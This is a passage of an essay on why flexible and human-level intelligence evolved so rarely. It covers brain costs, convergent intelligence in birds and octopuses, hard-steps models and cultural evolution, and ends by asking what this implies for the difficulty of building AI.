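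Parasites show the most extreme reductions. A *Sacculina* barnacle starts life as a free-swimming larva whose small brain helps it find a suitable crab and a good place to attach. It then injects a mass of cells into the crab and spends the rest of its life without a brain, as something like a root system with reproductive organs. Its ancestors were free-living barnacles that kept their brains as adults. Tapeworms also have simpler bodies than their free-living ancestors. Sea squirts, a popular example, don't quite fit because they digest much of their brain when they settle on a rock but then grow a new and larger one.

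The brains of some shrews, stoats and moles shrink by up to a quarter each autumn and grow back in spring. The animals think less well in winter, but they need less food when it is hardest to find.

Shrinking brains are good evidence that selection maintains brain tissue only when its benefits outweigh its burdens. They are much weaker evidence about whether intelligence is hard to design, because losing a structure is easier than building one. Many mutations can damage a brain or stop it growing, and a change in lifestyle is enough to make some of them useful. *Sacculina* would have lost its adult brain whether brains were easy or extraordinarily hard to evolve.

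### From a few generations to human intelligence

If the large-brained guppy lines accounted for half of the 15.4% gap, their brains grew by about 1.4% a generation. If ape brains kept growing at that rate, they would triple in size in 77 generations, or about 2,000 years. Tripling is roughly the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's, and it took human ancestors more than two million years.

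For brain size at least, the contrast supports Carter's view that weak or inconsistent selection determined the pace of evolution. But a breeder's early progress comes from genetic variants already in the population, and it normally slows as they are used up. Further growth then depends on new mutations. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* cites the speed of the guppies' response and its similarity in all three groups as evidence that existing variants were responsible. Five generations are far too few to show what happens when those variants run out.

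It is also unclear whether more of the same tissue leads to a new kind of thinking. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 female guppies from the seventh generation to find food under a red or a yellow disc, then switched the rewarded colour ten times. Some animals get better at this with practice, as though they had learned the rule that the colour changes. Neither the large-brained nor the small-brained guppies did, and both made more errors as the switches went on. The large-brained guppies relearned faster after each switch and remembered the previous colour better, but these were improvements in abilities guppies already had. Boussard and colleagues conclude that the extra brain tissue was not enough to produce the differences in strategy found between species.

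Learning may help evolution along, though these experiments only hint at how. Mery and Kawecki bred flies to prefer one fruit and let some of them learn which fruit was better. Being able to learn slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange, which the flies already liked slightly, and sped it up for pineapple, which they did not. Kawecki also cites a mathematical model in which learning lets a population cross a fitness valley, because an animal can make up for a poor inherited design by adjusting its behaviour. It is unknown whether this has ever happened in the evolution of greater intelligence.

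Breeding also removes the obstacle that matters most to the design-difficulty explanation, the fitness valley, where intermediate steps toward a better design reduce fitness. A breeder who keeps the young of the largest-brained fish favors larger brains at every step, including steps that would be harmful in a river. The lines could therefore cross a fitness valley without anyone noticing. Even if a much longer experiment produced a remarkably clever guppy, it would not show whether natural selection could have taken the same route.

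## Intelligence in separately evolved lineages

Intelligence had to evolve at least once for anyone to wonder why it is rare. This observation selection effect does not apply to the separate evolution of intelligence in crows and octopuses, so Shulman and Bostrom use those cases to judge how hard it is for intelligence like theirs to evolve.

A calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that, on planets with a civilisation, flexible animal intelligence also evolves an average of m times outside the civilisation's own ancestry. If these origins happen at random, the chance of at least two is 1 − (1 + m)e^(−m).

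| Average number of extra origins (m) | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.80 |

Intelligence evolved in birds and octopuses separately from the human lineage, giving Earth at least two origins besides our own. Someone who initially thought averages of 1 and 0.01 such origins per Earth-like planet equally likely should now favour 1 by about 5,300 to one. But the calculation treats each origin as an independent chance event, so the result depends on how independently these animals became intelligent.

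### Elephants and dolphins

*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) describes how large brains evolved in several groups of placental mammals, some with long separate histories. The ancestors of elephants split from ours about 100 million years ago, and those of dolphins somewhat later. Dolphin brains weigh up to 2.9 kg, and some dolphins have an encephalization quotient of 4 to 5, not far below the 6 to 7 that Mahon gives for humans.

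Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that judged elephants comparable to great apes, partly because they use tools and pass the mirror test. In this test, researchers mark an animal's head where it can see the mark only in a mirror. Joshua Plotnik and his co-workers reported in 2006 that one of three elephants touched the mark with her trunk. In the most telling experiment on dolphins, reported in 1984, Louis Herman and his co-workers taught two bottlenose dolphins artificial languages, one made of gestures and the other of sounds. The dolphins could follow new instructions whose meaning depended on word order.

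These cases are less independent than they look. Mahon finds that the main types of cortical neuron, their electrical properties and the circuits they form are remarkably similar across marsupial and placental mammals. Elephants, dolphins and apes all inherited a cortex from a common ancestor, and it grew larger in each lineage. These cases show that much greater intelligence can evolve more than once from small-brained mammals, but not how hard it was for the mammalian cortex to evolve.

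### Ravens against apes

Birds offer a better test, because their ancestors separated from ours 300 to 320 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a crow that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. But one clever act by one bird is weak evidence of how crows compare with apes in general.

Pika, Sima and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). They adapted tests that other researchers had given to chimpanzees and orangutans, with nine tasks about objects and six about social life. In one, an experimenter shook an empty cup, which made no sound, and then lifted another cup without shaking it. The bird had to infer from the silence that the food was in the other cup. The researchers tested eight hand-raised ravens at four, eight, twelve and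 sixteen months old, although one bird dropped out during the second round.

The ravens did about as well as the apes at comparing quantities and at judging what an experimenter was trying to do. They did slightly worse on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly worse at tracking food as cups moved around. Their scores hardly changed after four months of age, so they already had these skills by then.

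With only eight birds, the study could have missed a real difference despite the similar scores. Pika and colleagues also say the gap between ravens and apes varied significantly across kinds of task, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). And some tasks measure less than their names suggest. The "theory of mind" tasks, for example, include following a person's gaze, which Pika and colleagues say is only a precursor of understanding other minds.

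The result may also depend on who does the testing. The two experimenters had raised the ravens. Another group gave similar tests to four species of parrot, using experimenters who had not raised the birds, and the parrots scored no better than chance overall, though parrots have done very well in other experiments. Pika and colleagues suggest that their ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food, which could have lowered their scores. Low scores on a test designed for primates are hard to interpret. The ravens' high scores are more convincing, because an unsuitable test is more likely to lower scores than raise them.

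A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers let animals practise reaching into the open ends of an opaque tube to get food, then replaced it with a transparent one. An animal with poor self-control grabs at the food and hits the wall. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) reports that ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large. Chappell cautions that self-control is only one part of intelligence, and that experience with transparent objects may affect the scores.

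### Neurons in a bird's forebrain

In 2016, Seweryn Olkowicz and his co-workers counted the neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, which include crows. According to Chappell, these brains had about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size, and a larger proportion of them was in the forebrain than in mammals.

The most important part of the forebrain for this comparison is the pallium, which includes the cerebral cortex in mammals. Some crows and parrots have as many neurons in the pallium as some primates. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) concludes that mammals and birds reached these high numbers by separate routes. Mammals expanded the surface of the cortex, whereas birds packed more neurons into the same space.

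Even parrots and crows, which are fairly close relatives, have differently proportioned brains. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum. The figure is 0.98 in songbirds (the group that includes crows), 0.7 in other birds and 0.26 in mammals. This hints that parrots and crows enlarged their forebrains partly independently.

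These neurons seem to be useful. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more neurons in the pallium were more innovative. But *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* suggests that a bird may need more neurons than a mammal to do the same job, because birds lack pyramidal neurons, the mammalian cells whose long fibres connect distant parts of the cortex. Caspar and colleagues also calculate that body size accounts for 78 to 82% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers among mammals. The birds' behaviour is therefore better evidence of their intelligence than their neuron counts are.

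### Separate circuits made from inherited parts

Crows and apes might still owe their intelligence to a circuit they both inherited. In both birds and mammals, sensory information passes through three kinds of neuron in turn in the pallium. The first kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The second combines them, and the third sends the result elsewhere.

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the long dispute over this chain. In 1969, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued that the circuits were so alike that birds and mammals must have inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the circuits grew from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

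Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 provided new evidence. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, mice and geckos. To learn when each kind of neuron forms in chicks, they injected embryos with a chemical that newly formed cells take up. In the main chick circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other cortical neurons form before the ones that receive those signals. The chick circuit also grows from a region that in mammals mostly produces part of the amygdala and an area involved in smell.

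The researchers also compared which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, were similar in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, had become different types. The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found a similar pattern, except that excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus had also changed little. The third, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the stretches of DNA that control genes and found more similarity among excitatory neurons, especially between one region of the bird pallium and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

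Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and became alike because they do similar work. Their argument assumes that inherited circuits keep developing in the same way. Some other researchers count two cell types as inherited if the same genes are active in both, wherever the cells originate. The geckos also make the conclusion less certain, because one of their circuits forms in the same order as in mammals and another in the same order as in birds. The common ancestor may have had the beginnings of both.

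Experts still disagree. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, but the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's view. More recently, *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* stressed that vertebrate forebrains share many cell types despite their different layouts.

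In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of Rueda-Alaña's co-authors, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which develop in very different ways. Both kinds of wing are modified forelimbs, and the common ancestor of birds and bats already had forelimbs. Bird and mammal circuits seem similar in this respect, since each lineage evolved its own from partly inherited materials.

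Even if Karten was right, crows and apes evolved most of their intelligence separately, so the dispute has limited bearing on why intelligence is rare. Chickens and geckos have these circuits without anything like a crow's intelligence, so the common ancestor could have had them and been no more intelligent than a lizard.

Wrasses, a family of fish, hold shellfish in their jaws and smash them open against rocks or coral. Estienne and colleagues compared wrasse brains with those of other fish and found that the wrasse pallium has thick connections to the inferior lobe, a structure that birds and mammals lack. The lobe's function is largely unknown, and cracking shells is less impressive than what crows do. But the finding suggests that flexible behaviour does not always require a brain organised like a mammal's or a bird's.

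### Intelligence in a short, solitary life

Octopuses are the most independent case. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. They can unscrew jar lids, and some carry shells to use as shields. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto let untrained octopuses watch a trained one attack either a red or a white ball. The observers then mostly attacked the same colour as the trained octopus had.

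An octopus's life seems to offer little reward for learning. According to *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*, shallow-water species usually live one or two years, and some cold-water and deep-sea species perhaps seven to ten. A mother guards her eggs and dies after they hatch, so she can't feed or teach her young. Octopuses also live mostly alone, so the social brain hypothesis fits them poorly. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* treats cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, as a case in which intelligence evolved independently and without social living.

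Octopus intelligence is strong evidence against any version of the low-payoff explanation in which intelligence is worthwhile only for animals that live long or have parents to feed them. A young octopus grows its brain on egg yolk and whatever it catches, and it has only a year or two to benefit from what it learns. Its brain doesn't seem to be the reason its life is short. The optic gland makes a brooding mother stop eating, and she lives longer when researchers remove it.

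Octopuses are still consistent with the broader low-payoff explanation, because intelligence may have been unusually valuable to them. Piero Amodio and his co-workers proposed in 2019 that losing the external shell exposed their ancestors to predators. They argued that heavy predation kept these animals from evolving long lives, while moving without a shell opened up new ways of living that favoured flexible behaviour. Octopuses also lay many eggs at once, so their populations can recover quickly from losses and do not face the grey ceiling.

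Other explanations rely more on the animals' biology. *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* lists sharp eyesight, the unusually large nerve cells of molluscs, and an ability to edit RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes. If octopus intelligence depended on unusual nerve cells or RNA editing, that would partly support the design-difficulty explanation, because few other animals have these traits.

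The same article recommends a broader survey of learning in the nautilus, a cephalopod that has kept its shell. *Giant genome of the vampire squid* dates the split between nautiluses and the ancestors of octopuses to about 422 million years ago. If nautiluses learn as flexibly as octopuses, losing the shell cannot explain cephalopod intelligence. Poor learning in nautiluses would fit Amodio's account but would not prove it, because the two lineages have had so long to diverge in other ways.

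### Whether the common ancestor was lucky

All these animals inherited neurons. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so they may have been extraordinarily hard to evolve. Even if they were, every civilisation's planet would have them, and intelligence might then evolve there several times. The hard step could also have been a less obvious inherited trait. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. Shulman's slides include the possibility that the common ancestor's brain happened to be easy to extend.

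One reply is that earthworms and nematodes descend from the same wormlike ancestor and have stayed far simpler. The equipment they inherited was not enough for intelligence, so octopuses and vertebrates each had to evolve a great deal more. That equipment could still have been necessary, and comparing the ancestor's descendants cannot show how lucky it was that the equipment evolved. Shulman and Bostrom themselves note that computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, which makes it less likely that neurons depend on some extraordinary mechanism that we don't know about. They add that the models may still miss something subtle.

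The 2025 studies suggest that birds and mammals can form similar circuits from different excitatory neurons. If so, intelligence probably does not depend on inheriting one particular set of cell types.

### Whether these brains could support greater intelligence

If a crow's or an octopus's brain can't be scaled up, as Shulman and Bostrom warn, its evolution is weak evidence of how hard it is to find a design that can develop into a human mind.

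Brains scale better in some lineages than in others. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* compares how neuron density changes as the cortex gains neurons. By its figures, a primate lineage would need about 14 times as much cortex to have ten times as many cortical neurons. The other mammals it covers, including the group elephants belong to, would need about 49 times as much. An elephant's cortex may therefore be a poor starting point for evolving a much more powerful one.

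Birds look more promising. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* finds that birds with larger brains for their body size tend to pack their neurons more densely. Chappell attributes birds' small, dense brains to the need to stay light enough to fly, so the small size of a crow's brain may not reflect a flaw in its design. Nobody knows whether a 400-gram crow brain would work. Without pyramidal neurons, it might have trouble connecting its distant parts. There is even less evidence about how an octopus's brain would scale.

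None of these animals has reached human-level intelligence, so convergence cannot show that the remaining steps are easy. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the absence of human-level intelligence in other species is only weak evidence that it is hard to evolve. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, as humans have done by driving many species extinct and becoming the dominant tool-user. A civilisation would then usually find itself alone on its planet even if human-level intelligence evolved easily. Their argument does not provide evidence that it does evolve easily.

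### How much design difficulty remains

Shulman and Bostrom treat the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve as the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could be hard. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that intelligence evolves easily, a 45% chance that it is hard to evolve from the common ancestor, and a 5% chance that only the evolution of the ancestor's own traits was unlikely. If the expected number of additional origins is 0.01 in the second case and 1 in the other two, finding two additional origins changes the probabilities as follows.

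| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence evolves easily | 50% | 91% |
| It is hard to reach from the common ancestor | 45% | 0.015% |
| Only the ancestor's equipment was a fluke | 5% | 9% |

The starting figures are arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. The repeated evolution of intelligence makes it very unlikely that evolution needed extreme luck to get from the first nervous systems to minds like those of apes. It does not reduce the relative odds that such luck was needed earlier, before the first nervous systems.

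Convergence is compatible with moderate difficulty. An average of one extra origin per planet would make the evidence unsurprising, even though nearly every lineage would still fail to evolve intelligence. Workable designs could be rare enough to hold most lineages back for hundreds of millions of years, yet common enough for more than one to succeed. Low payoff could produce the same record if intelligence evolved only in the few lineages where it raised fitness overall. Convergence therefore limits how hard ape-like intelligence can be to design, but it doesn't show why most animals never evolved it.

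## Why only one species reached human-level intelligence

Flexible intelligence evolved several times, but only one lineage went on to develop language and technology that builds on itself, so biologists have a single case to explain. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out that nobody can repeat human evolution as an experiment, and that whatever enlarged other animals' brains may not have enlarged ours.

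### An enlarged primate brain

Over the past 3 million years, the space inside the skull grew from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, close to a great ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. Mahon reports that brains at first grew mostly in step with bodies, then more independently of them in the last 500,000 years. With 20-year generations, tripling in 3 million years is an average increase of only about 0.0007% per generation.

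*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls of hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. After allowing for body mass, the paper found that brains grew gradually within each species instead of jumping whenever a new species appeared. Brains grew faster in later species than in earlier ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. The acceleration fits a feedback in which larger brains favoured more culture, language or social life, which in turn favoured larger brains.

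A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human number is expected for a primate brain of that size, and only the total is remarkable. Human-level intelligence may not require an exact total. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the cerebral cortex in which some people had at least twice as many neurons as others.

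Enlarging a primate brain may not take many genetic changes. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which prolong growth before birth, could account for much of the human brain's greater size. It is less clear whether the extra neurons also had to be arranged differently. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until some 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of 430 cubic centimetres. Its toolmaking, at least, did not depend on a brain as large as ours, though nobody knows whether it had language.

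### At most one hard step since the chimpanzee

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the hard-steps model that at most one hard step is likely to have happened since then.

Suppose human-level intelligence required five hard steps and the last has just happened. In the model, each of the other four is equally likely to have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them happened in the last 6 million years is therefore about 4 × 6 million / 4.5 billion, or 0.5%. With seven hard steps, the chance is 0.8%.

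This limit does not apply to easier changes, any number of which could fit into 6 million years. It also does not show that any hard step occurred in that time.

### Selection that started late

*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), responds to the argument that AI might leap ahead suddenly because humans became far more capable than other apes within a few million years. Christiano argues that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that set humans apart. A chimpanzee's fitness hardly depends on designing technology or accumulating culture, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at both but that natural selection did not favor. Knowledge passed down the generations is very useful to a group, but an individual who passes it on may gain very little.

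Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make them much better at accumulating culture, where "simple" means achievable in about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for culture. He then gave rough probabilities for each candidate for the main reason other species lack advanced cultural skills.

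| Main reason | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without near-human abilities of other kinds | 40% |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| The skills are too complex for such species to acquire | 15% |

Only the last is a form of design difficulty. The percentages are guesses, as Ngo stresses, but his reasons for them are more informative.

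To support the first reason, he cites work on how accurately animals copy each other. If each generation copies a skill correctly with probability f, the skill lasts an average of 1/(1 − f) generations, which is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful. A commenter on the post objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the usefulness of culture might rise smoothly as more skills became easy enough to pass on.

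The second reason is closest to Christiano's. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and a listener may not share anything useful in return. But Ngo notes that many kinds of helpful behaviour evolved despite similar obstacles by starting among relatives. If a little culture would have helped chimpanzees even more than the altruism they already show, it is puzzling that they never developed it.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, asked whether a monkey that acquired a little culture would have more young. The disagreement depends largely on the answer. If it usually would not, natural selection would not have favored a little culture, and the low-payoff explanation is right about culture.

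*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* replies to Christiano that evolution moves in small steps, so a rapid gain in ability means that small genetic changes had large effects. This is compatible with Christiano's argument, since selection may only recently have begun to favour human abilities, even if small genetic changes could have produced large gains in them earlier. If small changes had such large effects, those abilities would also have been easier to reach once selection favoured them.

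### Copying that pays only in company

In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (1996), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson give a more precise reason why culture might not raise fitness. Many animals have traditions, and a review they cite found 97 examples in foraging alone. But in nearly all of them, animals learn things they could have discovered by themselves. A young monkey that follows its mother ends up near the foods she eats, and may work out on its own which ones are good.

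This kind of learning cannot build on earlier discoveries. If an early toolmaker found a way to strike better stone flakes, companions who merely spent time near the right stones would each have to rediscover it, while those who could copy what they saw would start from the improved method. General intelligence does not seem to be enough to give an animal this ability to copy. Capuchin monkeys use tools and live in groups, yet laboratory tests have found that they do not learn new skills by watching each other.

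Boyd and Richerson's model shows why copying might seldom evolve. Suppose that an animal has a 5% chance of learning a useful skill by itself, and that once in every 100 generations, on average, the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. Some animals inherit an ability to copy. Each of them watches one randomly chosen member of the previous generation, copies the skill if that animal has it, and otherwise tries to learn alone. If copying takes no more effort than learning alone, the average benefit of being able to copy, as a share of the skill's value, is

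(chance that the watched animal has the skill) × 0.99 × 0.95

Here 0.99 is the chance that the skill is still useful, and 0.95 is the chance that the copier would not have learned it alone. While copiers are rare, nearly every animal they watch had to learn alone, so only 5% have the skill. When every animal can copy, the skill survives from one generation to the next and most animals have it. The ability to copy spreads only if its drawbacks, such as the energy used by extra brain tissue, are smaller than this benefit.

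| Share of animals that can copy | Chance that the watched animal has the skill | Largest drawback at which copying still spreads (share of the skill's value) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 9% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 19% |
| 90% | 33% | 31% |
| All | 84% | 79% |

If animals have a 5% chance of discovering a skill alone, an ability to copy others that has a 20% drawback would provide a benefit about four times as large as the drawback if every animal had it. But the ability would die out unless about 81% of them already had it. The barrier is much lower for skills that animals can easily discover alone. If the chance of discovery is 50%, copying can persist with a drawback of up to 25% when copiers are rare and 49% when all animals copy. This may be why simple traditions are common and cumulative culture is not.

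The barrier would be somewhat lower if young animals watched their mothers instead of random companions. An animal with a rare inherited ability got it from its mother half the time, so the 50% row of the table applies. Copying could then spread despite a drawback of up to 8.9%.

This fitness valley is unusual because a second mutation would not help an animal cross it. The complete ability may arise repeatedly and die out each time because the animal's companions have nothing to teach it. Boyd and Richerson think that copying must therefore have begun as a side effect of something else. For example, theory of mind, the understanding that others have their own beliefs and goals, may have evolved to help animals predict their companions' behavior, and only later let them understand the purpose of a companion's actions. *The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) suggests that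 many animals became more sophisticated learners during the ice ages of the last 2.6 million years, but only human ancestors crossed the valley.

Once knowledge accumulates, it can grow much faster than genes change. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned was retained. The enormous difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do may therefore come from a much smaller difference between their brains.

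### Helpless infants and clever parents

In runaway selection, each increase in a trait makes a further increase worthwhile. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose that this happened to human brains because human babies are so helpless. A species with larger adult brains also has babies with larger heads, so they have to be born earlier to survive birth. Babies born earlier need care for longer, which requires cleverer parents with still larger brains.

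In their model, an infant that survives birth reaches maturity with probability

e^(−Mγ/I)

where M is the time from birth to maturity, I is the parents' intelligence and γ sets how dangerous childhood is. If 60% of infants survive, doubling M cuts survival to 36%, and doubling the parents' intelligence as well restores it to 60%. Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 for 100 generations from many starting points. Brains ran away only in populations that began with fairly large brains and early births.

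The pair then compared 23 groups of related primate species. Groups that wean their young later scored higher on a combined measure of intelligence, and weaning age predicted the scores better than brain size did. But weaning age is an imperfect measure of how helpless a newborn is. Barton and Capellini found that mammals suckle for longer when their brains grow a lot after birth, which suggests that late weaning may result from a large brain.

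The model offers a reason why human-level intelligence evolved in a mammal, although insects, fish and reptiles had much longer to evolve it. An egg-laying animal's skull can finish forming after the egg leaves the mother, so a larger adult brain does not require less mature young. It is less clear why runaway growth in brain size occurred in only one of the thousands of mammal species. Piantadosi and Kidd accept that something else must have brought human ancestors to the point where this growth could start, and ask readers to treat the theory as tentative.

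### An ornament for attracting mates

Dornhaus favours sexual selection as the explanation. In sexual selection, a trait such as the peacock's tail spreads because it attracts mates, even if it makes survival harder. She thinks other explanations don't account for why humans are unique, since many large mammals live on the African savannah and many primates live in groups. Early human populations did not grow as brains expanded, and may have shrunk severely at times, so she sees no clear sign that intelligence helped people survive. Sexual selection can produce extreme and largely arbitrary traits, which would explain why brains grew so fast in one lineage and not in its relatives.

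Population size is poor evidence for this, because selection depends on how individuals do compared with each other. Cleverer people could have survived better than others even if drought or disease kept the population small. Boyd and Richerson also give reasons to think human abilities help people survive. Foragers in the Kalahari have to find water, track game and make poison for their arrows, and people with the same kind of brain live in the Arctic. Humans became the most widespread mammal on Earth as hunter-gatherers.

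Sexual selection may still have contributed, since the same ability can help a person find both food and a partner. But some other explanations also depend on unusual circumstances, so the rarity of human intelligence is not a reason to prefer sexual selection over them.

### Language as a rare discovery

The remaining possibility is that human-level intelligence needed a feature of brain design that rarely evolves. Language is the obvious candidate. Ngo notes that no other animal has anything like a simple language, not even parrots, which can pronounce words. Human infants learn to speak so easily that they may depend on complex machinery that chimpanzees lack. He also considers a weaker version, in which language is hard for a chimpanzee to evolve but fairly easy for an animal whose general abilities have already improved.

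Parts of this machinery seem to be less rare. Songbirds learn songs by imitation but imitate little else, so evolution can produce accurate copying of one kind of behavior when that raises fitness. Louis Herman's trained dolphins understood word order, although wild dolphins are not known to use a language. Neither ability comes close to human language, and the difficulty could lie in combining them.

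Dornhaus dates human-like intelligence to between 250,000 and 50,000 years ago, because a great variety of stone tools, jewellery and signs of ritual appear only towards the end of that period. Brains had almost finished growing by then. The delay could mean that language arrived suddenly in brains that were already large, or equally that knowledge accumulated slowly and only then became rich enough to leave clear traces.

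### Evidence that could tell these explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, though some will be hard to test.

| Explanation | Why other animals have not followed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection started late | Cultural skills rarely gave an individual more young | Fairly simple changes would suffice, and progress would be quick once selection favoured them |
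| Copying needs company | Copying has little value until most animals do it | General copying evolves only where some other benefit first made the ability common |
| Helpless infants | They lay eggs, or began with small brains or mature newborns | Newborns became more helpless as brains grew |
| Sexual selection | Their mates prefer other traits | Intelligence improved success in finding mates more than survival |
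| Rare discovery | The necessary design hardly ever arises | Humans have a complex inherited mechanism that other apes lack |

The skulls that Püschel and colleagues studied are evidence against one version of the last explanation, in which a single mutation suddenly produced the modern brain. Brains grew gradually in several hominin species, including Neanderthals after their ancestors had separated from ours. Each of these species must have had variants that enlarged the brain, and selection must have favoured them. A rare change in wiring could still have come first, in a shared ancestor, and made larger brains worth having. Skulls can't easily rule this out, because they show a brain's size much better than its connections.

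A direct test of Christiano's view would be to breed monkeys for their progress towards technology. Ngo expects Christiano to predict that the monkeys would progress more steadily than human ancestors did, but Ngo leans slightly towards a similarly sudden rise. The experiment would take many thousands of years, so geneticists might instead learn how many changes separate human from chimpanzee language abilities and whether each was useful by itself. Many small changes that were each useful when they appeared would favour the payoff explanations, while a few changes that were useless until all were present would favour a rare discovery.

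González-Forero and Gómez-Robles recommend turning each explanation into a model that predicts how brains and bodies grew, from birth to adulthood and from one hominin species to the next. Researchers could keep the models that best match data from fossils and living people. Two explanations may predict the same adult brain but different growth during childhood. However, a model can match the data for the wrong reasons. In the model they discuss, brains grew as a by-product of selection on fertility, a cause that few researchers had considered.

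More than one explanation may be right. Boyd and Richerson's explanation requires some earlier benefit that made theory of mind common, and Piantadosi and Kidd suggest that people became good at reading intentions because infants cannot meet their own needs. Caring for helpless infants, perhaps with help from other adults, could therefore have brought human ancestors past the barrier to copying. Each part of this account is uncertain, but the account requires only an unusual combination of circumstances, not an exceptionally rare design.

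### Why a second species may never appear

The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to design, partly because humans reached that level so recently. Suppose other species reach that level at random, with some average wait, and that humans have had it for 250,000 years, the early end of Dornhaus's range.

| Average wait for another species | Chance that none has appeared in 250,000 years |
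|---|---|
| 1 million years | 78% |
| 10 million years | 98% |
| 100 million years | 99.8% |
| 1 billion years | 99.98% |

Finding no second species is what we should expect in every row, so it can hardly tell us which row is correct.

The first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so, however much time passes. Mills and colleagues use the phrase "pulling up the ladder" for an innovation that destroys the conditions in which it could arise again. Life may have done this by outcompeting any newer forms of life or by filling the air with oxygen. All other hominins are now extinct, and humans may likewise have driven them out. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, though the timing alone does not prove that humans were responsible.

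Shulman and Bostrom note that pre-emption might fail if most intelligent species could not handle objects well enough to make technology. A planet could then have several such species, none of which dominated the others. But of the intelligent animals they discuss, only dolphins and whales seem to lack this ability.

Pre-emption also affects what we can learn from the time before humans. If crows or octopuses had founded a civilisation 50 million years ago, humans would probably never have evolved. We should therefore expect to find no earlier civilisation, even if intelligence evolves easily. The time between the first animals as clever as apes and the first civilisation is more informative. If that step usually took only a million years, most civilisations would find a gap of about that length in their own past. A much longer gap would suggest that the step is slow, but it wouldn't show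 whether the cause was a low payoff or a scarcity of designs.

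## Which explanation carries over to engineering

The rarity of intelligence suggests a simple argument that AI will be hard to build:

1. Few lineages have evolved flexible intelligence, and only one has reached the human level.
2. This is because evolution seldom comes across a workable design.
3. If evolution seldom comes across a design, engineers will also struggle to find it.
4. Engineers will therefore struggle to build human-level AI.

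If intelligence is rare because it seldom raises fitness, its rarity doesn't show that AI is hard to build, since selection would remove intelligence however easy it was to design. Its rarity also doesn't show this if evolution's difficulties come from something engineers can avoid, such as having to make everything out of living cells.

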